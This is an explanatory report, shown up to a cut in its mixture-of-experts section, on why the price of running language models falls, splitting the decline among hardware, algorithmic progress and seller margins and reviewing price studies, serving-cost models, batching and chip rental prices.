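# Why the price of running language models falls: hardware, algorithms and margins

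## What goes into the price of a token

A large language model is a program that generates text, computer code and other output by predicting one small piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models and charge customers to send them requests over the internet. The price of a given level of performance has fallen several-fold a year. It can fall because computing hardware gets cheaper, because models and software need less computing, or because sellers accept a smaller profit. The mix of these causes affects how long the price can keep falling, since engineers can keep improving chips and software after sellers have no profit margin left to give up.

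### How sellers charge

Sellers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages roughly three quarters of an English word. They publish list prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input (the customer's prompt), output (the text the model generates) and cached input (prompt text that the seller's machines recently processed and kept). To calculate the bill, the seller multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by its rate and adds the results.

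The table below gives six list prices from late 2026, in dollars per million tokens. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and tracks their prices. Those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the other four come from *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), which recorded the rates in October to calculate the cost of its experiments.

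| Model (developer) | Input | Cached input | Output | Output ÷ input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 2.00 | 0.17 | 6.00 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 3.3 |

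Output tokens cost three to five times as much as input tokens. Cached input costs between a fiftieth and a fifth of the normal input rate. This discount matters most for agents, models that work through a task in many steps, because they resend the earlier conversation at each step. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, a hypothetical step with 20,000 tokens of cached history, 2,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost 0.8 cents for the history, 1.6 cents for the new input and 4 cents for the output. Without the cache discount, the history alone would cost 16 cents.

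A seller can therefore cut an agent's bill by lowering the price of cached input, which few people watch. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Sol and its successor GPT-6.1 Sol at the same $2 for input and $10 for output, but it cut the price of cached input from $0.20 to $0.10. A price study that tracks only the standard input and output prices would miss that change.

Many customers also pay more or less than the headline rate. Anthropic charges half price for batch processing and does not include promotional prices in its price list. OpenAI doubles its rates for a faster mode. For prompts above 272,000 tokens, it generally doubles the input rate and raises the output rate by 50%.

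### Why output costs more than input

Serving a request takes two phases, prefill and then decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the full model.

In each run, the chip must fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, from memory and do arithmetic with them. It does both at once, so the slower job determines how long the run takes. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta (one whose weights anyone may download and run), has 70 billion weights that fill 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can read 3.3 terabytes a second and perform about 10^15 operations a second, according to the specifications used in *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025). At those peak rates, one new token for one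 user takes about 42 milliseconds of reading and 0.14 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. In prefill, one reading of the weights serves every token in the prompt. Once a prompt passes about 300 tokens, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and the chip does useful work nearly all the time.

Sellers recover much of the loss by batching, which means generating answers for many users from each reading of the weights. But the chip must also read a separate key-value cache for each user. For every token so far, this cache holds a pair of vectors (a key and a value) from each of the model's attention layers, the parts that relate a token to earlier ones. The cache saves the model from recomputing the conversation at every step, but the chip has to reread it each time. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language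 Models*, put the cache for Llama 3 70B at 1.3 gigabytes after 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes after 128,000. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had an older design that stores far more per token. At 128,000 tokens, its cache would take 618 gigabytes, compared with 350 for its weights.

Erdil calculated the effect on cost for Mistral Large 2, a model from the French company Mistral that stores about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens of conversation, generating each new token requires reading 36 gigabytes from the cache. At $2 per H100-hour, those reads alone cost $6.06 per million output tokens, and adding more users to the batch barely reduces this cost.

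Cached input relies on the same record. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how the company's agent software only adds to the end of a conversation, so the start stays identical and the servers can reuse the earlier computation. The seller skips most of the prefill and passes part of the saving on to the customer.

For Llama 3 70B with short prompts, Erdil estimates that decode uses about 17% of the chip's arithmetic capacity and prefill probably uses 50% or more. Input should then cost about a third as much as output, which was OpenAI's price ratio for GPT-4o in 2024. More generally, he estimates that utilisation differs by a factor of three to five, so cost alone could explain every ratio in the table. But prices follow costs only loosely. Sellers mostly charge the same rate per token for short and long prompts, although long ones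 cost more to serve. OpenAI also waives its long-prompt surcharge for people who use Codex, its coding tool, through a ChatGPT account, which looks like a commercial choice.

### From serving cost to price

Two identities connect the machines to the price list:

*serving cost per token = hourly cost of the hardware ÷ tokens produced per hour*

*price per token = serving cost per token ÷ (1 − gross margin)*

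Serving cost covers hardware, power and operations, but not training. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the seller pays that cost.

*Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) gives a small real example of the first identity, using a model that only picks which other model should handle a request. The paper prices an H100 at $6.88 an hour and reports a measured throughput of about 126 million tokens an hour, four fifths of them input. That gives a cost of 5.4 cents per million tokens. A seller who wanted a 50% gross margin would charge 10.8 cents.

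*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) calculates the hourly cost from a $285,000 server with eight GPUs (the chips that do the computing), 18% on top for networking and storage, repayment over five years at 9.33%, and charges for upkeep and hosting. If the server is busy 70% of the time, a busy GPU-hour costs $2.40 before electricity. At 90% it costs $1.90, and at 50% it costs $3.40, so idle time can nearly double the cost on the same chip and model. Most public calculators ignore this. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) surveys more than 15 of them and finds that over 90% accept only a model name and token counts. The identity stays correct as long as the hourly cost and the tokens per hour both cover idle hours as well as busy ones. Poor use of the hardware then lowers the tokens per hour.

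A newer chip costs more per hour to rent but also does more work in that hour. Erdil's rental prices for three successive generations of Nvidia chips are $0.42 an hour for the V100, $1.50 for the A100 and $2.10 for the H100. Hardware price-performance, the computing work that a dollar buys, is therefore a more useful measure than the hourly rate. Algorithmic progress is any fall in the computing needed for a given result that does not come from better chips, and it appears as more tokens per hour from the same hardware.

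### Splitting a fall in price

In an invented example, a seller pays $2.80 an hour for a machine that produces a million tokens an hour, and earns a gross margin of 60%. Later, the cost of the same computing work has fallen by a factor of 1.4, better models and software have tripled the tokens per hour, and competition has pushed the margin down to 40%.

| | Before | After | Factor | Natural log | Share of the fall |
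|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost per hour | $2.80 | $2.00 | 1.4 | 0.336 | 18% |
| Tokens per hour | 1 million | 3 million | 3 | 1.099 | 60% |
| 1 − gross margin | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 22% |
| Price per million tokens | $7.00 | $1.11 | 6.3 | 1.84 | 100% |

The three factors multiply to 6.3. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, and each driver's share is its logarithm divided by the total.

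The $5.89 fall in price can't be split reliably in dollars between the margin and the cost of serving, because their shares depend on the order in which they fall. The smaller margin accounts for $2.33 of the fall (40%) if it comes first, while serving still costs $2.80, but only $0.56 (9%) if it comes last. Measured in logarithms, the margin's share is 22% in either order.

Researchers follow the same convention. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) separate the drivers by dividing one yearly factor by another and plot the result on a log scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts their estimate of the algorithmic part, 3.22-fold a year, to its natural logarithm, 1.17.

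With costs unchanged, a cut of 20 percentage points in the margin lowers the price more when the margin starts higher. A drop from 60% to 40% lowers the price 1.5-fold, while a drop from 90% to 70% lowers it threefold. A seller with a 60% margin who gives up all of it lowers the price 2.5-fold, and can't go further without selling at a loss.

### Fixed capability and cost per task

The price of a fixed level of capability falls over time, but the price of the best model on sale has not fallen steadily. Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, points out that OpenAI's leading model at the time, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch. To track the price of a fixed level of capability, Appenzeller chose a score of 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and found the cheapest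 model that reached it in each month.

The method has weaknesses. He acknowledges that developers can train a model on a benchmark's questions, which raises its score more than its ability. He also took the simple average of input and output prices, which gives output too much weight if customers send more text than they get back.

Still, comparing prices at a fixed level of capability reveals falls that no single price list shows. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $10 for input and $50 for output. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score on Artificial Analysis' index of model performance at $2 and $10. The price per token for that level of performance fell to a fifth in about ten weeks, though the Sol line's input and output prices had not changed.

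Customers want finished tasks, however, and the cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses. Reasoning models generate long stretches of working before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. When Artificial Analysis (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, both models were listed at $10 and $50 and got the same score, but Astra generated 27,000 output tokens per task and cost $3.26, while Fable generated 78,000 and cost $7.63. The cost also varies with a model's reasoning setting. At its lowest setting, Astra cost $0.82 per task, a quarter of its cost at the highest, at the same price per token.

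So a newer model can save its users much less than its lower price per token suggests. If the new model in the invented example needs twice as many tokens per task, the cost per task falls 3.15-fold instead of 6.3-fold. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues price a whole benchmark run, which they say partly explains why they found slower declines than earlier studies of token prices.

The cost per task can also rise less than the price per token. GPT-6 Astra's list price was 2.5 times that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its cost per task at the highest setting was only about 60% higher, because it used fewer tokens. OpenAI had trained it to do this and to need fewer retries. Failed attempts also cost money, and *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) accounts for them by dividing the cost of an attempt by the model's accuracy. At 4 cents an attempt and 80% accuracy,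 a correct answer costs 5 cents.

### What outsiders can observe

List prices are public, but the serving cost and margin behind them are usually private. Erdil suspects that AI companies have their own cost models and have not released them, and *Who Pays for Thinking?* treats public prices as context, "not observed supplier costs". The final price in the invented example, $1.11, fits a serving cost of 67 cents with a 40% margin or 33 cents with a 70% margin equally well.

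Real price cuts are ambiguous in the same way. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a flagship model priced at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor. A company earning a 60% margin could have made the whole cut by accepting 50%, with no gain in efficiency. Alternatively, its costs could have fallen by a fifth while its margin stayed the same. Two models from different developers are unlikely to cost exactly the same to serve, so the matching prices probably owe something to competition.

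Three kinds of evidence help to estimate how much of the fall in list prices reflects lower serving costs, and how much of the fall in serving costs comes from hardware. Statistical studies try to infer both from prices alone, engineers measure serving costs directly on machines they control, and sellers' own accounts occasionally reveal something about their margins.

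## What statistical studies of prices find

Estimates of how fast the price of a given capability falls range from about twofold to 900-fold a year. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers priced. Appenzeller's 2024 article and a March 2025 study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, followed the price per token of the cheapest model above a given score. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) updated Epoch's work by measuring the cost of reaching a score. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) priced a correct answer, and Gundlach and colleagues priced a whole benchmark run. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index for the whole market.

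| Study | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Tokens | 2021–2024 | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI | Tokens | 2021–2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer | May 2024–Feb 2025 | 3.2-fold (AIME), 24.5-fold (MATH-500) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run | Apr 2024–Nov 2025 | 5.3-fold (GPQA Diamond), 11.7-fold (AIME) |
| Roodman | Reaching a score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
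| Zhu | Tokens, adjusted for quality | 2025–2026 | 2.1-fold |

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. AIME and MATH-500 consist of competition mathematics problems.

### Why the estimates differ

Prices fall faster at higher levels of capability. Epoch AI used six benchmarks and treated each record score as a threshold. Among the models that reached each threshold, it selected those cheaper than every earlier one and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their prices over time. The fitted price falls about 12-fold a year for GPT-3's score on MMLU and 40-fold a year for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond. The MMLU target is almost the same as Appenzeller's, and the two studies agree on the rate there. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern within GPQA Diamond, where the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

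Short periods also produce extreme rates. Epoch's figure of 900-fold per year is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, and it is based on four prices over seven months. They start with GPT-4o at $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and end with Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, at $0.12 in December. The price fell 62-fold in that time, and the yearly rate extends the same pace to a full year. If Phi 4 is excluded, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash become the next models to set record lows, and the same regression gives roughly 150-fold per year. Epoch cautioned at the time that its fastest trends were also its most recent and might not last.

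Roodman's 13-fold average since 2023 is much lower than Epoch's earlier median, though prices in individual cases still fall faster. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats an example from the report in which the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a rate of more than 80-fold a year.

The results also depend on whether a study measures the price per token or the cost of completing a task. Epoch's 2025 study excluded reasoning models because they use so many more tokens. It did check the cost of whole evaluations for six of its trends and found similar declines; the largest difference was 200-fold against 400-fold. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says the study "isn't ideal evidence", partly because it leaves out reasoning models, and puts the decline at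 very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. It gives the example of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. A score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The cost of reaching that score fell about threefold, even though the price per token must have risen almost threefold.

Erol and colleagues include failed attempts in the cost of a correct answer. For each problem they take the cheapest option, which can be a human expert if no model is reliable enough. Their measure therefore falls when a model gets cheaper or first solves a problem that previously needed a person. They report that the part of the cost above a fitted floor halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME. The yearly rates in the table are calculated from these halving times, so they also exclude the floor, and the whole cost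 fell more slowly.

They also recalculated the final costs without each type of model. Without reasoning models, the AIME cost would have been about five times higher, while removing small, cheap models made almost no difference. On simple addition, the cost would have been about 15 times higher without the small models. This suggests that new kinds of models drove much of the decline, but the calculation uses list prices, so it can't separate sellers' costs from their margins.

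Zhu finds the slowest decline. Tracking each model's own price, as statistical agencies do for software, gives a fall of only about 10% a year, because sellers tend to release cheaper models instead of repricing old ones. After adjusting for quality, the decline is 0.73 log points a year, or about twofold. Most of the 3,208 models in Zhu's data are not the cheapest at their level, so the index is closer to how the market prices quality than to the lowest price available. Zhu also finds that the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

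The index is also sensitive to contamination, the leaking of benchmark questions into training data. When Zhu dropped the benchmarks flagged for contamination, the ranking of models barely changed, but the yearly rate changed by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the headline figure. A small error in the measured performance gap between two models can therefore change a price index a lot.

### Comparing open and closed models

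None of these rates shows why prices fell. Gundlach and colleagues try to find out by comparing open-weight models, which many companies can host, with the market as a whole. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive, took the lowest price on offer for each model, and multiplied it by the number of tokens that the model used in Epoch's benchmark tests. For GPQA Diamond, this gave 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted the equation

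*log(price of benchmark run) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time*

The logit of a score is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. It stretches the top of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts about as much as one from 50% to 68%. The coefficient *c* gives the yearly change in price at a constant score.

Their main results use only the price-performance frontier, which leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score. The table gives the yearly fall in price, with 90% intervals in brackets. SWE-bench Verified is a test of software engineering, and the AIME problems come from a mock version of the competition.

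| Benchmark | Models | Frontier only | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | All | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) |
| GPQA Diamond | Open-weight | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 1.2 (0.6–2.4) |
| AIME | All | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) |
| AIME | Open-weight | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 2.7 (1.4–5.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |

To split the fall, they assume that competition already holds open-weight prices close to cost, so that those prices fall only for technical reasons. Dividing the overall decline by the open-weight decline then gives the effect of shrinking margins. Dividing the open-weight decline by the improvement in hardware, which they put at 1.43-fold a year, leaves algorithmic progress. Taking logarithms turns these factors into shares:

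| Cause | GPQA, frontier | AIME, frontier | GPQA, no restriction | AIME, no restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 21% | 15% | 27% | 18% |
| Algorithmic progress | 70% | 48% | −12% | 32% |
| Competition | 9% | 37% | 85% | 50% |

On the frontier, the algorithmic factor is almost the same for both benchmarks, at 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year. Its share of the price decline differs because the estimated effect of competition is 1.2-fold for GPQA Diamond and 2.5-fold for AIME.

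The estimate of competition's effect is weak because it is the ratio of two uncertain numbers. If their errors were independent, its 90% interval would run from about 0.4 to 3.4 for GPQA Diamond and from about 0.8 to 8.2 for AIME. These intervals are rough because the samples overlap, but both include 1, which would mean competition had no effect.

The AIME figure also implies a very large fall in margins. A factor of 2.5 a year compounds to 4.2 over the 19 months of data, enough to cut a seller's gross margin from 90% to 58%, or from 80% to 15%. The GPQA figure requires only a drop from 60% to 50%. Sellers charge the same rate per token for science and mathematics, so a smaller margin should reduce the cost of running both benchmarks about equally. The frontiers contain different models, which may explain part of the gap between the two figures.

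Another explanation is that closed models improved faster at mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues assume that open and closed models make technical progress at the same rate, because open models have trailed closed ones by a few months to a year. If closed developers found cheaper ways to solve mathematics problems before open ones did, the method would count their progress as competition.

The assumption about open-weight prices is more plausible, since a host with a large markup invites others to undercut it. It also doesn't require hosts to sell exactly at cost, because a constant markup doesn't affect the trend. A shrinking markup, though, would make algorithmic progress look faster than it was. In an earlier version of the analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues agreed with a reader that many hosts set their prices with fast responses in mind, and hoped that using the cheapest host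 for each model would limit the problem. That version estimated the open-weight decline at 3-fold to 12-fold a year, depending on the method.

The hardware factor seems to contain a minor error. Robi Rahman of Epoch AI, whose analysis they cite, reports that performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. They treated this as a 30% fall in cost, which gives a factor of 1.43. Correcting the error would lower hardware's share for GPQA Diamond from 21% to 16%. Using the newer estimate from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), 49% a year since 2023, would instead raise it to 24%.

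Restricting the sample to the frontier matters far more. This removes over half of the GPQA Diamond sample, and without it the open-weight price falls only 1.2-fold a year, with an interval that includes rising prices. Hardware alone would then more than explain the decline, so algorithmic progress would have to be negative. Models are unlikely to have become less efficient in 2024 and 2025. Many open-weight models are probably chosen for their speed or for skills that GPQA Diamond doesn't test, which is roughly how Gundlach and colleagues explain the slower trend.

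They defend the restriction by pointing out that buyers who care about cost will choose models on the frontier. The restriction is reasonable for measuring what such buyers pay, but it probably makes technical progress look faster than it is, because the cheapest of a growing number of models tends to get cheaper even if the typical model does not. So the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress is best read as applying to the best-value models.

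### A rival decomposition

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, attributes 103.7% of the fall in cost to productivity growth and −0.9% to GPUs, but doesn't show how he derived either number. In this kind of accounting, productivity is a residual, the part of the fall that the measured inputs don't account for. If Du measured cost by list prices, as he does elsewhere in the paper, the residual would include any cut in sellers' margins as well as better software. He lists competitive pressure among the causes. The negative figure for GPUs would make sense if he used the price of a chip or of an hour's rental, which can rise while the cost of computing work falls, but there is no way to check this.

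Du compiled 62 prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted models into tiers by price per million input tokens: above $5, from $0.50 to $5, and below $0.50. A model line that gets cheaper can leave its tier, and the decline is then missing from that tier's trend. Du also applies the tiers inconsistently, listing GPT-4 as a top-tier model but using the fall from its $30 price to GPT-4.1's $2 to illustrate the middle tier. His half-lives of 1.1 years for the cheapest tier and 1.55 years for the middle one correspond to declines of only 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year, and he does not hold capability constant.

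The paper's second calculation does adjust for quality, using a rough score from 0 to 100. By this measure, productivity rose about fourfold in 2024 but only 3.5% in 2025. This small rise is hard to reconcile with the price declines that Gundlach et al. and Roodman measured over periods that include 2025.

Du also claims that competition replaced technology as the main force behind falling prices in May 2024. He split the prices at each possible date, fitted separate trends before and after, and found that splitting at 1 May 2024 improved the fit most, with a test statistic of 5.74 and a p-value of 0.005. But there are only 16 prices before the break and 44 after it, and trying many dates makes a large statistic more likely to occur by chance. Standard tables for a break at an unknown date put the 5% threshold at about 5.9, slightly above Du's result.

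Pricing may still have changed that spring, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5, a sixth of GPT-4's original input price, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. Gundlach and colleagues also noticed a change in the overall price trend around May 2024 and suspected that cheap open models had forced down the prices of later closed ones. Neither analysis establishes whether GPT-4o was cheaper because OpenAI accepted a lower margin or because the model cost less to run.

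### The rising cost of the best model

The cost of getting the highest benchmark score has risen. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each record-setting model on their three benchmarks and found that it rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Each trend rests on only five to seven models, so the exact rates are uncertain. Costs rose even though tokens generally became cheaper, because the best models grew larger and used many more tokens.

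Some of the progress on benchmarks reflects higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among models on the price-performance frontier, the logit of the GPQA Diamond score rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 when they held the cost of running the benchmark constant. Spending mattered less on AIME, where the same adjustment lowered the rate from 2.6 to 2.2. For record-setting models, the GPQA Diamond rate was 1.00 with or without the adjustment, but there were only seven such models.

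A new capability may not stay expensive. At the upper end of Epoch AI's range of 5- to 10-fold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. According to the newsletter, the decline could slow because very small models may never handle general, multi-step work well. Developers often make cheap models by distillation, training them to imitate larger ones, and such models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks. The price of practical work may therefore have fallen less than the benchmarks indicate.

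## What engineering measurements show about cost

Engineers estimate serving costs by running models on machines with a known hourly cost, or by calculating the costs from chip specifications. Erdil's cost model uses the second method for open-weight models on Nvidia chips, and he compared its results with the speeds and prices that real hosts offered.

### Chip performance and rental prices

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It divided the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant dollars. This ratio grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Hardware may therefore explain little of the fall in token prices in one year and much more in another, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed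 a constant rate of improvement.

Hardware costs also differ between sellers. Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit.

Epoch's measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so it gets the same score for both. A seller who switches to 8-bit arithmetic can produce up to twice as many tokens, but the measure shows no gain.

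Peak arithmetic also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which often limit serving speed. Li (2026) built an index for Epoch AI that includes both, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with sales data and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The capacity to run agents per unit of arithmetic therefore rose about 1.8-fold.

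Over the longer run, memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years from the mid-2000s to 2025, while memory size and bandwidth doubled about every 3.3 years. Much of the recent gain in serving probably comes from racks that link 72 chips closely enough to share one copy of a model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each. An older server with eight H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy leaves 41 gigabytes per chip for users' key-value caches. A rack of 72 GB300s holding one copy has 277 gigabytes per chip left for them.

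Extra memory can greatly increase throughput even when the rack stays the same size. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 and about a third more peak performance per dollar. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured up to 2.83 times the GB200's throughput on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and attributed the gain to the extra memory.

Chip makers report even larger gains. Nvidia says that one GB300 can serve 57.5 coding agents at once, compared with 1.4 for one H200, in a test by Artificial Analysis. The test replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run within set limits on speed. A chip that can barely meet the limits with one agent scores very low, even if it could serve many agents slowly, so a looser limit would probably shrink the gap. On AgentX, a test by Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) in which over 95% of the input comes from the cache, Nvidia says that the GB300's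 cost per token for one very large model is, at best, a tenth of the H200's.

More capacity doesn't guarantee lower prices, because demand can grow faster. Rental prices for AI chips rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise for the H100. The table gives other examples from IntuitionLabs, which compared providers' price lists, and the investor Tunguz, who used a spot-price index.

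| Chip | Source of price | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | AWS, prepaid | $5.19 (Aug 2026) | $5.97 (Oct 2026) | 15% |
| H100 | Runpod | $3.29 (Aug 2026) | $3.99 (Oct 2026) | 21% |
| H100 | Lambda | $2.99 (2025) | $3.99 (Oct 2026) | 33% |
| B200 | Spot index | $2.31 (early Mar 2026) | $4.95 (six weeks later) | 114% |

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows a steeper rise over two years, from $2.12 to $5.45 for the newest group of chips. But several of those chips weren't yet on the market at the start, so much of the rise could come from the changing mix of chips. The group that includes the H100 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06.

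Renting an H100 from Lambda now buys 25% less computing per dollar than in 2025, because the price has risen and the chip is no faster. Erdil's cost estimates assume $2 an hour and would double at Lambda's current rate. Companies that own their chips, or signed long contracts before the price rose, avoid the increase. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage will raise the price of the most capable models while everyday users move to smaller ones.

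### Batching

In the simplest version of Erdil's model, the chip time needed for one output token is the larger of two quantities:

*reading time = size of the weights ÷ (users in the batch × memory bandwidth)*

*arithmetic time = operations per token ÷ operations per second*

The table applies this to Llama 3 70B with 16-bit weights, using an H100's peak speeds and a price of $2 an hour. The last two columns add the 1.3 gigabytes of cache that each user needs after 4,000 tokens. One H100 can't hold the whole model. Splitting it across several would raise the speeds but, in this simple calculation, leave the costs unchanged.

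| Users in batch | Tokens per second per user, short prompt | Cost per million tokens, short prompt | Tokens per second per user, 4,000 tokens | Cost per million tokens, 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | $23.57 | 23 | $23.79 |
| 10 | 24 | $2.36 | 22 | $2.58 |
| 100 | 24 | $0.24 | 12 | $0.45 |
| 303 | 24 | $0.08 | 6 | $0.30 |
| 1,000 | 7 | $0.08 | 2 | $0.24 |

With short prompts, each added user lowers the cost until the batch reaches about 300, when arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. Beyond that, adding users slows the answers without lowering the cost. When each user has 4,000 tokens of history, reading the caches keeps the cost above $0.22. Memory can also run out before the batch gets that large, since 303 such caches would take up 394 gigabytes, about the memory of five H100s.

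Tests on real machines show the same trade-off between speed and cost. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes tests of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system by the industry group MLCommons. With five requests at a time, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests at a time, it produced 48,929 tokens a second in total but only 32 per user, and one user in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token. If the system costs the same per hour in both cases, each token costs about 61 times as much with five requests as with 1,536.

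Sellers don't choose the cheapest setting, because customers value speed. To match the market, Erdil had to assume that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of generation speed. His full model, which adds network delays and more realistic chip speeds, puts the cost of Llama 3 70B at $0.70 per million tokens when each user receives 83 tokens a second. The cost would be $0.11 per million if the chip's arithmetic capacity were fully used. A seller could therefore cut its costs several-fold just by serving customers more slowly.

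A growing seller can also lower its costs by filling its batches, but only until they are full. This saving counts as algorithmic progress in the split between hardware, algorithms and margins, even if the model and software stay the same.

### Smaller models

Generating each token with a smaller model requires reading less data from memory and doing less arithmetic. Erdil estimates that, with 8-bit weights, Llama 3.1 405B costs $1.31 per million tokens and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is also faster, costs $0.27.

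Distillation helps a small model approach the quality of a large one. In ordinary training, a model learns which token came next in each passage. In distillation, it can also learn the probabilities the large model assigned to other tokens. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the large model might give "Canberra" 95% and "Sydney" 3%, which is more information than the right answer alone. A developer who can't see the probabilities can instead train the small model on text the large one wrote.

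*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) divided accuracy by power use for each year's best small model and chip that could run outside a data centre. This ratio rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025. The paper attributes a factor of 3.1 to improved models and 1.7 to improved chips.

The factor of 3.1 is the rise in accuracy, from 23.2% to 71.3% of questions, so it doesn't mean that the same answers became 3.1 times cheaper. Perfect accuracy would add only another factor of 1.4. The factor of 1.7 matches the fall in average power, from about 293 watts to 171. But the chip that represents 2023, the Quadro RTX 6000, has a data sheet from March 2019, so the improvement took longer than two years.

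The split between models and chips is different when measured by energy, because newer chips also finish sooner. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold, combining a 3.1-fold gain from models with a 5.9-fold gain from chips. Some of the chips' gain may belong to the models, since a model that uses fewer weights per token also finishes sooner. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran one query at a time. A batch of 64 on data-centre chips gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule, so their split may not hold for commercial servers.

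One simulation of a day's traffic estimated the savings from sending easy questions to small models on Apple computers and the rest to Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, on an H200. Perfect sorting cut the cost by 74%, and sorting with 80% accuracy cut it by 59%. Most of the saving came from using smaller models. The large model served only 16 users at a time, so a seller that serves more users at once would probably save less. The saving also shrinks on hard questions, because the best small model handled 89% of chat requests but only 65% of a set of reasoning problems.

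### Mixture-of-experts

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small network that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, about one-eighteenth of the total. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token.

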